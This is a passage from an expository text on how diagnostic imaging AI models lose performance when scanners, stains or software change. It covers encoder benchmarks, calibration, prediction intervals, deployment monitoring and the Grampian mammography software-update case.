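All 15 encoders scored between 0.98 and 0.997 on Acevedo. Sharma and Tapadiva report that scores fell by 34% to 72% on the other datasets, although their individual scores give a slightly wider range, from 29% for RedDino on MLL23 to 75% for another encoder on Raabin. They call MLL23 the most shifted of the three, but the average score was lower on Raabin (0.35, against 0.55 on MLL23). A measure of how much the images differ may therefore be a poor guide to how much performance will fall.

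The ranking of the encoders also changed. DinoBloom-L was the best on Acevedo and Matek, but fifth on Raabin and tenth on MLL23. A laboratory with images like MLL23's that chose DinoBloom-L for its source score would get a macro-F1 0.15 lower than with RedDino. The rank correlation between source and target scores was 0.62 for Matek, 0.43 for Raabin and 0.27 for MLL23. When each of the four datasets served as the source in turn, the best encoder on the source also ranked first on the target in only four of the 12 pairings.

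Some of this reshuffling was bound to happen because the source scores were so close. The Acevedo test set has about 3,000 images, so the standard error of an accuracy near 99% is roughly 0.2 percentage points, about the same as many of the gaps between encoders. Image size also affected the ranking. Every encoder received images of 224 × 224 pixels, but DinoBloom's default is 518 × 518. At 518 × 518, DinoBloom-L would have ranked near the middle on MLL23, still behind RedDino and the smaller version of DinoBloom.

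On MLL23, the classifier built on the middle-sized DinoBloom-B correctly identified only 16% of lymphocytes and misclassified 57% as neutrophils. DINOv2-B, which had no special training on blood cells, correctly identified 82% of the lymphocytes in the same images.

Calibration also got worse. Expected calibration error averaged 0.004 on Acevedo and 0.35 on the other datasets, where the classifiers were often confident and wrong. A hospital that sent only low-confidence cells to a specialist would therefore miss many of the errors.

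DinoBloom's results barely changed when the researchers altered the stain colour in software, but the model performed poorly on the real Metafer images. The article gives no figures for the synthetic test, so it's unclear how strong the simulated stains were. A developer who had relied on that test alone would still have expected DinoBloom to cope with MLL23. The real images were also produced with a different lens, camera and preparation process, and changing the stain colour doesn't reproduce those differences.

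The experiment doesn't isolate the cause of the failure, because the four datasets differ at once in site, stain, preparation, scanner, patients and who labelled the cells. The team also split the images at random, so cells from one patient could appear in both the training and test sets, which may have made the source scores too high.

DinoBloom's pretraining also makes the results harder to interpret, because it included Matek, Raabin and MLL23, three of the four datasets, and left out only Acevedo. Earlier exposure to a dataset should help. In a separate experiment, training another encoder on labelled Matek images raised its score on Matek from 0.50 to 0.78 and on MLL23 from 0.61 to 0.76. DinoBloom's fall on MLL23 is therefore surprising, but without a target dataset that is new to the model, we can't tell how much its earlier exposure helped. The results are good evidence that a high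 source score does not ensure a high score on other datasets, but they give little indication of which part of the imaging process to fix.

### Underspecification

Models with the same validation score can behave differently under other conditions because the development data don't determine which features a model should use. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) call a training method underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data.

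For a simple example, let x₁ measure the shape of a nucleus and x₂ the colour of the dye around it. Suppose that in the development laboratory the two numbers happen to be equal for every cell. Three models calculate a score and flag the cell if it is above 0.5:

| Model | Score | Abnormal cell, development laboratory (x₁ = 0.7, x₂ = 0.7) | Same cell, paler stain (x₁ = 0.7, x₂ = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
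| A | x₁ | 0.70, flagged | 0.70, flagged |
| B | ½x₁ + ½x₂ | 0.70, flagged | 0.55, flagged |
| C | x₂ | 0.70, flagged | 0.40, missed |

No test in the development laboratory can distinguish these models, however many cells it includes. The developer has to vary the stain.

D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a network that grades diabetic eye disease. The versions differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training images. All ten did about equally well on ordinary test images, but their results diverged on images from a type of camera that was missing from the training data.

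In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained a range of models to detect breast cancer in patches of lymph-node tissue, then tested them on slides from a hospital that had supplied no training images. Among models with 95% accuracy on images from the training source, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The spread remained wide when the team averaged each type of model over ten training runs, so random seeds can't explain all of it. Training on artificially altered images reduced the variation but didn't eliminate it.

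A drift test result applies to the trained model that was tested, not to every model trained the same way. If a manufacturer retrains with the same data, code and settings but a new seed, the new version could have the same validation score but a different operating domain. A developer can train ten versions, keep the one that does best in drift tests, and then confirm its results under conditions that weren't used to choose it.

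### Does source accuracy predict target accuracy?

Despite examples like these, accuracy at the source often predicts which models will do better elsewhere. Miller and colleagues evaluated more than 3,000 models, mainly on everyday photographs, and plotted each model's accuracy on the source images against its accuracy on a different set, using a scale that stretches values close to 0% and 100%. For several pairs of datasets, a straight line explained more than 99% of the variation between models. The models usually did worse on the new images, but by a predictable amount. The lymph-node slides were one of the exceptions to this straight-line pattern.

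Mahbub and Biswas compared 44 chest X-ray models using source images from the US National Institutes of Health. The rank correlation between the models' AUCs on the source images and their AUCs on outside datasets was 0.86 to 0.89 for three datasets, but only 0.29 for a fourth. The fourth dataset covers only pneumonia, while the source AUC is an average over 14 findings, so this mismatch in the task probably explains much of the difference.

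The researchers' own method, STAMP, needs no images from the new hospital. It favours models whose outputs are similar for two X-rays of the same patient but vary between patients. Its average rank correlation over the four datasets was 0.72, compared with 0.73 for the ordinary source AUC, so its main benefit is that it doesn't need diagnostic labels. When they restricted STAMP to pneumonia, its correlation on the fourth dataset rose from 0.31 to 0.66.

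A strong correlation over a whole dataset can also hide the opposite relationship in part of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from four sources and tested them on a fifth. The models' accuracy on the first four sources and their accuracy on the fifth had a correlation of 0.86. The researchers then used an optimisation program to search for images from the fifth source on which models that were more accurate on the first four did worse. They found a subset of 55,000 images, about three quarters of the total, with a correlation of −0.60. Certain conditions of the lining of the lung were more common in this subset (68%) than overall (61%).

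The program selected the subset for its negative correlation, so the subset is not a representative sample of patients, and its size doesn't mean that models with higher source accuracy are worse for most people. But the team checked the subset on models the program hadn't used, and randomly chosen images kept the positive correlation, so the subset seems to reflect a real pattern. A hospital that treats many patients like those in the subset could do worse by choosing the model with the highest source accuracy.

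Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found a negative relationship on the lymph-node slides without selecting images. They retrained the last layer of ten pretrained networks for different lengths of time. In nearly every network, the versions with higher source accuracy had lower accuracy at the new hospital. They also found negative relationships, of varying strength, on four of five other datasets. They argue that earlier studies missed these relationships partly because they compared too narrow a range of models.

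*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that source accuracy correlates positively with accuracy on new data because many popular test datasets don't include the harmful changes they are supposed to test, such as a background colour that goes with disease at one hospital and with health at another. If so, a benchmark can make source accuracy look like a safer guide to performance in use than it is.

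The size of the gap between models' source scores can explain why these findings seem to conflict. If one model has 70% accuracy at the source and another has 99%, the second will probably be better at a new hospital too. Source scores are much less useful for choosing between models with 99.5% and 99.7% accuracy, as in Sharma and Tapadiva's results, and developers usually face this kind of choice. Even with a perfect rank correlation between source and new-hospital performance, the best model could still fall below the performance floor, because rank correlation measures only the order of the models.

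### Regular shifts in the embeddings

If a scanner changed every embedding in the same way, a developer could predict the scanner's effect from a few slides. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this pattern in PLISM, a dataset of restained and rescanned tissue. The paper plots embeddings of 225 small areas of bowel cancer, all with one stain, for each of seven scanners. The points formed a cloud of similar shape for each scanner but in a different position, so changing the scanner seemed to add a nearly constant offset.

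Suppose the offset is exact, so that an image with embedding z on scanner A has embedding z + c on scanner B. A linear classifier calculates the log-odds of disease as w·z + b, where w and b are fixed numbers learned in training. On scanner B the result is

w·(z + c) + b = (w·z + b) + w·c

so every image's log-odds changes by the same amount, w·c. AUC stays the same, but the probabilities are wrong. If w·c is −0.8, a patient with log-odds of 0.6 on scanner A (a probability of 65%) has −0.2 on scanner B (45%) and drops below a cut-off of 50%. An offset could therefore help explain why Thiringer and colleagues found calibration less stable than AUC. The developer could correct an exact offset by scanning some slides on both machines, averaging the differences between embeddings and subtracting the result.

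The evidence for an offset comes from one encoder and one stain, and the plots reduce each embedding to two dimensions. Clouds of points that look alike in those two dimensions can differ in the others. Filiot and colleagues conclude that correcting finished embeddings would remove only part of the shift. They got better results by fine-tuning, which adjusts the encoder's weights. In a test of finding the same piece of tissue in images from other scanners, fine-tuning raised the score from 0.91 to 0.99, out of a maximum of 1. The improvement began in the middle layers, so they think the solution has to go deeper than the output.

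Fine-tuning also helped with images from hospitals that had supplied none of the fine-tuning data. Before fine-tuning, a clustering program grouped one encoder's embeddings of lymph-node tissue partly by hospital and not at all by whether the tissue contained cancer. Afterwards, the groups matched the cancer labels fairly well and the hospitals hardly at all. All ten encoders improved on a benchmark that measures whether similar embeddings come from similar tissue or from the same hospital, and their average score rose from 0.72 to 0.87. But the team notes that the benchmark doesn't measure diagnostic accuracy at a new site. More varied training data alone may not be enough either, since extra slides from other hospitals helped only some of the classifiers in the sarcoma study.

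Sharma and Tapadiva tried removing a simple shift from the blood-cell embeddings. Deleting the three directions in which the datasets differed most raised the average macro-F1 on the target datasets by 0.063. Recentring and rescaling each target's embeddings, using the true labels to balance the cell types, raised it by 0.098. Macro-F1 had dropped by about 0.5 on average, so most of the loss remained. A constant offset may be a reasonable approximation when the same stained slide is scanned on two scanners, but it doesn't account for a change of laboratory.

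### Calibration at a new site

Temperature scaling, a common way to correct a model's confidence, divides its raw scores by a constant, T. A value above 1 makes the model less confident. The developer chooses T using labelled images, usually from the source dataset. In the blood-cell study, the classifiers were already well calibrated on the source, so the best T was close to 1, and applying it elsewhere reduced the calibration error only from 0.35 to 0.32. With 32 labelled images from the target dataset, the error fell to about 0.09. In a two-class model, temperature scaling also can't undo a constant offset, because dividing a log-odds of −0.2 by any positive number leaves it negative.

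Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, looked for calibration methods that work without labels from the new site. They trained 420 models on eight tasks, four of them medical: lymph-node slides with different stains, mammograms from different scanners, chest X-rays and retinal photographs. Models that started from a foundation model were better calibrated on the shifted images than models trained from scratch. Averaging the predictions of three models also improved calibration.

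More surprisingly, calibration under shift also improved when the researchers added photographs of textures, unrelated to the diagnosis, to the calibration images at a ratio of about one to ten. For models trained from scratch, it improved on all eight tasks, likely because fitting the correction on unfamiliar pictures makes it lower the model's confidence. However, adding the photographs often made calibration worse on source images and was generally harmful when the researchers combined several models.

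A developer who compares methods for correcting calibration only at the original hospital may pick one that makes the model too confident at the next. Choosing the method that does best under shift could make the model too cautious at the original hospital. The domain statement needs a separate limit for calibration, tested at each site or scanner, because good sensitivity doesn't show that a model is well calibrated.

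### Predicting performance at a new hospital

A developer who has tested a model at several hospitals can use the differences between their results to estimate how it might do at another. Suppose a model's sensitivity at eight hospitals, converted to log-odds (logits), has a mean of 2.2 with a standard error of 0.2, and the true values vary between hospitals with a standard deviation, τ, of 0.5. A logit x converts back to a sensitivity of 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), so 2.2 corresponds to 90%.

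The usual 95% confidence interval is 2.2 ± 1.96 × 0.2, or 1.81 to 2.59, which corresponds to a sensitivity of 86% to 93%. This interval describes the average over all hospitals of this kind. A single new hospital can be well above or below the average, so its range has to include the variation between hospitals:

mean ± t × √(τ² + SE²) = 2.2 ± 2.45 × √(0.5² + 0.2²) = 2.2 ± 1.32

SE is the standard error, and t comes from Student's t distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of hospitals minus two, which is six here. The result, called a prediction interval, runs from 0.88 to 3.52, which corresponds to a sensitivity of about 71% to 97%.

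A label that gave only "90% sensitivity (86% to 93%)" would report the average accurately but mislead the next buyer. If the minimum acceptable sensitivity were 90%, about half of all new hospitals would fall below it, and about one in five would fall below 85%.

Testing more patients at the same hospitals would barely narrow the prediction interval. A developer might get the figures in the example with about 160 diseased patients at each site. The next table shows how the interval would change with different tests if the mean stayed the same.

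| Test | Sensitivity at a new hospital |
|---|---|
| Eight hospitals, about 160 diseased patients each | 71% to 97% |
| The same eight hospitals, unlimited patients | 71% to 97% |
| 30 hospitals, about 160 diseased patients each | 76% to 96% |
| Eight hospitals that vary less (τ = 0.2) | 84% to 94% |

Reducing the variation itself helps most. A developer might do this by limiting the domain to one scanner and a standard staining procedure, or by making the model less sensitive to differences in scanners and staining. The smaller domain would support a stronger claim for each hospital inside it.

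All these intervals assume that the new hospital and the eight in the sample were drawn at random from the same population. They also assume that the logits follow a bell curve, which eight results are too few to check. The estimate of τ is rough, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.0. The blood-cell study had only three target datasets. With three sites, the multiplier t would rise from 2.45 to 12.7, and the interval would cover almost every possible sensitivity.

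Manufacturers rarely choose test hospitals at random. They tend to use large teaching hospitals that have digital archives and staff who can run a study. If all eight hospitals used recent slide scanners, the interval wouldn't apply to a new clinic that photographs smears with a smartphone, because the study didn't vary the imaging device. The clinic would have to measure the model's sensitivity on its own images.

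## Keeping a deployed model within its domain

Before relying on a model, a hospital can run an acceptance test to measure the model's performance on local images. Once the model is in use, staff have to keep checking both the images and the results, because a scanner, its software or the staining can change at any time.

### A local acceptance test

The hospital first compares its equipment and settings with those on the label, then runs the model on past cases with known diagnoses. By the formula given earlier, the hospital needs about 184 diseased cases to have a good chance of showing that a model with a true sensitivity of 95% meets a floor of 90%. Breast screening detects cancer in roughly 8 of every 1,000 women, so collecting 184 cancers would take about 23,000 consecutive screens. Most hospitals would have to add known cancers from their archives.

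Archived images may no longer resemble current ones. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) used images from 2016 to set the cut-off score for Google's mammography model. In 2023 they ran the model at 12 screening sites in London without letting its results affect anyone's care. At one of the two services that run the sites, the model would have recalled 11.3% of women for further tests, compared with 3.8% for the first human reader. At the other, the figures were 12.3% and 5.3%. The team reviewed the recall rates after about two weeks and raised the cut-off, which lowered the model's rates to 6.7% and 10%. The AUC was 0.98 throughout, so the model still ranked cancers above healthy cases and only the cut-off was wrong.

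An acceptance test therefore also needs recent images, even if their diagnoses aren't known yet. Pathology laboratories have an advantage because they can rescan old glass slides on their current scanner, although the stain may have faded.

A silent run is also known as shadow mode. The Royal College of Radiologists (2026), the UK professional body, describes one in its March guidance, *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*. Its example is a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Auditors compare the model's output with the radiologist's report and re-examine the X-ray when the two disagree. If there were 100 collapsed lungs and the model flagged 7 that the radiologists had missed, its "enhanced detection rate" would be 7%.

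In this audit, an X-ray counts as a true negative if the model flags nothing and the report lists no abnormality. If both missed a collapsed lung, the audit would count that X-ray as a true negative and overestimate the model's sensitivity. To find such cases, a radiologist could read a random sample of the X-rays on which the model and the report agreed.

After the test, a hospital can introduce the model in stages. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mayo Clinic in the United States does this. Staff first check that the right images reach a new model and that the computers can keep up. Volunteer radiologists then try it in their normal work. If it does well, it becomes available to everyone, usually at one site first.

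### Checks during use

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss | Response to an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device and protocol metadata | A new scanner, software version or setting | Anything the file doesn't record, such as the age of a lamp | Withhold the image from the model and send it to a human reader |
| Image quality | Blur, folds, bubbles and pen marks | A sharp, clean image with an unusual stain | Clean, recut or rescan the slide |
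| Detector of unfamiliar images | An image unlike those in a reference set | A small change that matters to the model | Have a specialist read the case independently |
| Batch monitoring | A change across many images or results | A failure confined to a rare disease | Find the cause, and suspend the model if the change is large |
| Newly labelled cases | Actual diagnostic errors | Errors in cases whose outcome isn't known yet | Suspend or recalibrate the model, or narrow its domain |

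#### Metadata

Radiology images usually come in the DICOM format, whose header records the scanner model, software version and many settings. Software can read the header before the diagnostic model runs. Mayo Clinic runs 17 of its own imaging models, together more than 10,000 times a week. Its monitoring software sends an alert when a new scanner model appears or a setting falls outside the range seen before.

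One of these models outlines arteries in the head and neck on CT scans. Specialists take a median of 19 minutes to correct its outlines, compared with 44 minutes to draw them from scratch. In 2024 it began to fail more often. Each failure looked different, but an annual review showed that many came from new photon-counting CT scanners, which often produce very large images with thin slices. The model could run for more than an hour on such a scan before stopping without a result. Cook and colleagues changed the rules so that the model no longer receives images larger than 512 × 512 pixels or slices thinner than 0.5 millimetres. They are also developing a new model for these scanners.

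Metadata can also change when the images stay the same. A Mayo Clinic model that maps nerve fibres in the brain stopped receiving scans because someone had changed the series description in the header. Staff noticed that its weekly run count had dropped to zero and ran it by hand until they updated the routing rules.

Rejecting an image is safe only if someone else then deals with the patient. The Royal College of Radiologists gives a hypothetical example in which a model moves urgent head scans to the top of the radiologist's list, but is approved only for adults. A radiographer sees a brain haemorrhage on a child's scan and assumes the model will flag it. It doesn't, and the child waits several hours. The hospital's solution is to move every child's head scan to the top of the list automatically.

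#### Image quality

*GrandQC* (Weng, Seper and colleagues, 2024) is free software that checks tissue slides for faults. One network finds the tissue, and another outlines air bubbles, slide edges, blurred areas, pen marks, folds, foreign objects and dark spots. On 318 test slides, the outlines of fault-free tissue had a Dice score of 0.92 to 0.94, depending on the magnification. The check takes less than a minute per slide on an ordinary computer with a consumer graphics card.

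The software sometimes mistakes the pigment in melanoma for air bubbles, and on some slides from one make of scanner it labels fatty tissue as dark spots. A laboratory can switch off the check for either fault. The software doesn't check stain colour or section thickness, so a sharp slide with an unusually pale stain could pass.

Weng and colleagues also compared slides from 19 pathology departments. Within a single department, the affected area could differ by up to 20% between slides. The best results came from a research collection prepared with special care, which is a reason to be cautious about drift tests that use only research slides.

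A laboratory still has to decide how much blur to accept. It should base that limit on tests of its diagnostic model, because blur that a pathologist would tolerate can make a model miss tumours, as it did with the prostate cancer detector. Software that excludes the faulty areas could also remove a small tumour under a fold.

#### Unfamiliar images

A detector of unfamiliar images compares each new image with a reference set. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested one on 898 chest X-rays from a British hospital trust. (Several of them work for the company that makes the monitoring platform.) A foundation model turned each X-ray into an embedding, which the team reduced to 27 numbers. They then calculated

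T² = (z − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − m)

where z contains the 27 numbers for one X-ray, m is their average over all the X-rays, and S describes how they normally vary. A difference counts for more in a direction in which images rarely differ. For example, being 2 units from the average adds 1 to T² if the standard deviation in that direction is 2, but adds 16 if it is 0.5.

The detector flagged 78 X-rays, or 8.7%. The team attributed 90% of these to real quality problems, most often a badly positioned patient. However, they had set the threshold near the 90th percentile of T² in the same set of X-rays, so the detector would have flagged a little under 10% of them regardless of their quality. The study did not test whether the diagnostic models made more errors on the flagged X-rays.

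#### Monitoring batches

A single odd image may reflect one unusual patient, but a run of them suggests that the process has changed. *Clinical Validation and Post-Implementation Performance Monitoring of a Neural Network-Assisted Approach* applies this idea to a leukaemia test that measures cells in a fluid without taking pictures. The laboratory would declare drift only if at least five samples from one day deviated in the same direction. Over six months, 26 of 874 samples triggered alerts, but no day met that threshold.

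Hospitals can monitor a model's outputs in a similar way. A common method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Suppose a model normally flags 10% of X-rays, and the hospital wants to know if the odds of a flag double, which would raise the rate to 18%. Each flagged X-ray adds 0.60 to a running total and each unflagged one subtracts 0.10, but the total can't go below zero. At the normal rate the total tends to fall back to zero. At 18% it rises by an average of 0.03 per X-ray until it crosses the alarm limit.

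Luis and colleagues used CUSUM charts, adjusted for age and sex, to monitor two commercial chest X-ray models. Most outputs were stable, but four findings triggered alarms. The team tested many findings without correcting for the number of tests, so some of these alarms may be due to chance. They have no results for a second trust because the platform deleted its monitoring data after 30 days, before anyone extracted them.

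A higher alarm limit reduces false alarms but delays real ones. *KAISEN* (2026) measured this trade-off with models that predict disease risk. The test introduced a shift into each of 48 simulated runs and tried three limits, expressed as multiples of the normal standard deviation:

| Alarm limit | Shifts detected | Median delay, in monitoring periods | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 of 48 | 0 | 59 |
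| 6 | 40 of 48 | 1 | 27 |
| 8 | 38 of 48 | 2 | 11 |

Doubling the limit eliminated four fifths of the false alarms and led to only three more missed shifts. The delays include only detected shifts, and at least seven shifts went undetected at every limit. These models don't use images, so an imaging department would need to repeat the test with its own data.

False alarms also accumulate when a hospital monitors many quantities. Testing 20 image properties every day, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would produce about 30 false alarms a month. A Bonferroni correction would reduce that to one or two, but it often makes real drift harder to detect, according to simulations of 30-day monitoring cycles in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026).

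#### Newly labelled cases

Comparing the model's results with confirmed diagnoses is the most direct check, but usually the slowest. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) recommends it for scheduled audits rather than real-time monitoring, because it needs labels. In the retrospective part of their study, Kelly and colleagues had to follow women for 39 months to count cancers that screening had missed. Their silent run included only 73 screen-detected cancers among 9,266 women, too few to show a modest fall in sensitivity.

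Hospitals can get an earlier warning by tracking how often the model and the radiologist disagree. The Royal College of Radiologists suggests that a rise from 3% to 8% between two audits could prompt a review. With 100 cases per audit, that is a rise from three disagreements to eight, which could easily be chance. With 400 cases per audit, it is a rise from 12 to 32, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

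The disagreement rate can also fall because readers stop checking the model's results carefully. Luis and colleagues asked four junior radiologists at one trust to accept or reject a model's results in ten sessions over three months. The fitted acceptance rate rose from 71% in the first session to 83% in the last. The radiologists may have learned when to trust the model, or they may have become less careful. The study could not determine which, because it had no confirmed diagnoses.

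If a model reports X-rays on its own, there is no radiologist's report to compare with its output. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the model has called normal. An audit should also give separate results for different patient groups, as *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends.

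### Why a changed image may not mean lost performance

*Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) tested a tumour classifier on lymph-node slides from five hospitals. Three hospitals that used the same scanner served as the reference. The other two used different scanners, and their images differed greatly from the reference images by every measure.

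| | Hospital with Hamamatsu scanner | Hospital with Philips scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the reference (Mahalanobis), compared with normal variation | about 130 times | about 270 times |
| Change in AUC | about −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.05 |

The images that were further from the reference did not reduce the model's performance. A monitor that measured only distance would have raised an alarm at both hospitals, with the stronger alarm at the hospital where performance had not dropped.

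The effect also depends on the model. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) used slides from the same five hospitals to test a conventional network they had trained on images from the three reference hospitals. Its AUC held up well at the other two.

The earlier formula for a constant offset helps explain this. A scanner that adds c to every embedding changes the log-odds of disease by w·c. Suppose each embedding has two numbers and the classifier's weights are w = (0, 4). A shift of (5, 0) leaves every prediction the same because w·c is 0. A much smaller shift of (0, −0.3) lowers every log-odds by 1.2, which would reduce a patient's predicted probability from 65% to 36%, possibly without any alarm from the image detector.

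A fall in a model's confidence is a useful warning, but steady confidence is weak evidence that the model still works. At the hospital where AUC fell, the predicted probabilities bunched near 50%, and Guan and Zhou found that a measure of confidence tracked performance closely. However, they had only two new hospitals, and the blood-cell classifiers that Sharma and Tapadiva tested were often confident and wrong.

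### Comparing each patient with the development data

In May 2026 the Paragon Health Institute, a US policy organisation, proposed that doctors receive a warning when a patient's image is unlike those used to develop a model. Coleman (2026), in *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, calls this Digital Similarity Analysis. After a warning, the doctor could decide not to use the model, seek confirmation of its result, or use the result with less confidence.

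Coleman argues that a description of the patients in the training data isn't enough. A patient can belong to a well-represented age group and sex and still have an unusual image, perhaps because of the scanner or how the operator used it. Independent certification could test a wider range of images, but Coleman expects it to be expensive, especially for rural hospitals, and it would not assess each patient's image. The proposed comparison would be voluntary, and the manufacturer or a contractor would run it so that the development images could stay confidential.

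The similarity score would combine four measurements of the patient's image: its similarity to the training images as a whole, the share of training images that closely match it, its similarity to the test images as a whole, and its similarity to the closest test image. Coleman would give the test images more weight because they provide the evidence of performance. This is sensible, since a model may have been trained on a type of image but never tested on it.

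Choosing how to measure similarity is the hard part. Coleman lists several existing methods, but they were designed for other purposes. The structural similarity index compares an altered image, such as a compressed one, with its original, so it might give images of two healthy patients a low score just because their anatomy differs. SIFT matches features regardless of size or rotation, so it could miss a change in scale that affects the diagnosis. The Fréchet Radiomic Distance compares whole sets of images, so it would need adapting to assess one patient.

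The proposed software would also not use the features that the diagnostic model extracts, because manufacturers want to keep those secret. Two models developed on the same images would therefore receive the same similarity score for a patient, even if only one of them failed. This can happen, since D'Amour and colleagues' ten retinal networks had the same training data but gave different results on a new type of camera.

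A developer could test a similarity score on images with known diagnoses. Suppose the score flags 100 of 1,000 images, and the model is wrong on 20% of the flagged images and 5% of the others. The score is informative, but 45 of the 65 errors are in images it didn't flag. If the error rates were 6% and 5%, the warning would be almost useless. Coleman acknowledges that an unusual image doesn't predict a failure and that the thresholds for a warning still need testing.

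### A mammography software update

Between 2016 and 2019, a routine update to mammography machines in Grampian, Scotland, changed their images enough to disrupt Mia, a commercial cancer detector from Kheiron Medical Technologies. Researchers discovered the problem later, when they ran Mia on 55,916 past screens, so it did not affect anyone's care. All five machines were the same Hologic model.

Mia gives each screen a score from 0 to 1 and recommends recall above a cut-off. At Kheiron's original cut-off of 0.1117, it would have recalled 47.7% of the women, while the screening service recalled 5.0%. Kheiron used some of the local data to choose a new cut-off of 0.2938. This brought the monthly recall rate down to between 8% and 13% at first, but it later jumped to between 24% and 39% on four of the machines.

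The jumps came on different dates. The image headers showed that each coincided with an upgrade of that machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia had not changed, and the human readers' performance stayed about the same.

Kheiron then set separate cut-offs for images from before (0.2712) and after (0.4319) the upgrade. There were so few cancers after the upgrade that the researchers had to supply 35 more for this step. The table gives the results for 45,444 screens that Kheiron had not used to set the cut-offs.

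| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Recall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, original cut-off | 98.3% | 52.1% | 48.3% |
| Mia, one cut-off per software version | 91.4% | 87.6% | 13.0% |
| First human reader | 86.1% | 95.2% | 5.4% |

The correction avoided about 16,000 recalls, but Mia missed 21 cancers that it would have found at the original cut-off. The recall rate was still more than twice the human reader's. An automatic check of the software version could have raised an alarm at the first image from each upgraded machine, before any change was visible in the recall rate.

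Roschewitz and colleagues, a team that included Kheiron researchers, later developed a way to correct scores without diagnoses, by matching the distribution of new scores to the old one. If a score of 0.60 is higher than 95% of scores on the new software, and 0.40 was higher than 95% on the old, the method converts 0.60 to 0.40. About 250 recent cases were enough for mammography. On one unfamiliar make of machine, the method raised the sum of sensitivity and specificity from 130% to 165%. On two other makes, the sum barely changed, but the method restored the intended balance between sensitivity and specificity.

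The team also simulated a software update by sharpening the images, and the correction quickly restored the balance. They did not test the correction on the actual upgrade in Grampian. The method assumes that the disease is as common as before and that the model still ranks cases correctly. If cancer became twice as common, the method would wrongly push the scores back down. The researchers therefore suggest waiting a few days before applying a correction, so that someone can look for other causes.

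Recent studies have found similar problems. In the retrospective part of their study, Kelly and colleagues found that Google's model recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026), Blum, Morant and colleagues compared a single cut-off with a separate one for each of three devices in a Swiss screening programme. Their data included only 130 cancers in total, so a cut-off for any one device would rest on few cases.

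### What radiology departments should do after an update

The Royal College of Radiologists includes the Grampian case in an appendix on scanner and software updates. Its short account combines results from two different cut-offs. The recall rate of nearly 50% came from the original cut-off, and the threefold rise came from the later one.

The appendix also describes an update to the diagnostic software itself, a program that measures lung nodules. When a hospital ran the old and new versions on the same scans, the two versions disagreed about the number of nodules in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the difference in measured size was large enough to change the follow-up. To find out which version was more accurate, the hospital would need an independent measurement of the nodules.

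The College advises departments to compare results before and after any such update and to recalibrate the model if necessary. This is easiest if the hospital runs a fixed set of cases through each new version of the diagnostic software. For a scanner update, the set must include raw data that the updated scanner software can reprocess, or fresh scans of a phantom, because finished images from the archive won't show the change.

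For routine monitoring, the guidance has four steps:

1. List every AI device in the department, with its software version and installation dates. UK regulations have required this since October 2024 for software that helps to interpret images made with ionising radiation.
2. Decide what to monitor: how staff use the model, whether it receives the right images, and how accurate it is.
3. Collect the data, including results for different scanners and image-processing software.
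4. Act on problems by contacting the supplier and reporting incidents to the hospital and the national regulator.

Each department should also name a person responsible for monitoring. The College leaves the size of audits and the thresholds for action to local committees, which should consider the clinical risk. That is reasonable because a model that flags collapsed lungs needs closer attention than one that measures organ volumes. As with a performance floor, committees should set their thresholds before they see any results.

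### Adding a scanner to the domain

When a hospital buys a scanner that isn't on the model's label, it can keep the old one for use with the model, have specialists read the new images unaided, or wait for the manufacturer to extend the domain. In the United States, the manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve in advance how it will extend the domain. It submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended change, the tests the changed product must pass, and the possible effects on safety. If the model passes the agreed tests on a new scanner, the manufacturer can add that scanner to the label without another application.

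A plan for adding scanner B to the domain of the hypothetical blood-smear classifier described earlier could require the manufacturer to obtain smears from 400 adults with abnormal cells and 400 without, and image them on scanner B at each of the domain's 15 combinations of stain and focus. The floors remain 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, with 95% confidence overall. After a Bonferroni correction for the 15 settings, the classifier must detect at least 377 of the 400 abnormal smears and clear at least 342 of the 400 normal ones at each setting. If it detects only 370 abnormal smears at one setting, that setting stays outside the domain for scanner B.

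The plan should also say whether the manufacturer may choose a different cut-off for the new scanner. If so, the manufacturer has to choose it using smears that are not in the test set, because tuning and testing on the same smears would make the results look too good. The plan could require the manufacturer to image some smears on both scanners and some twice on scanner A, to check that switching scanners changes only a few more diagnoses than repeating the scan on scanner A does.

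A plan covers only the changes it describes. If it lists scanner B with software version 2.0, a later update to version 2.1 could put the images outside the domain again. The manufacturer could include updates in the plan and specify a smaller test for them, such as 200 smears imaged before and after. An automatic correction like the one Roschewitz and colleagues developed would also need prior agreement, since it changes the output of an authorised device. They say manufacturers would have to negotiate such "change protocols" with regulators and keep people involved in overseeing the results.
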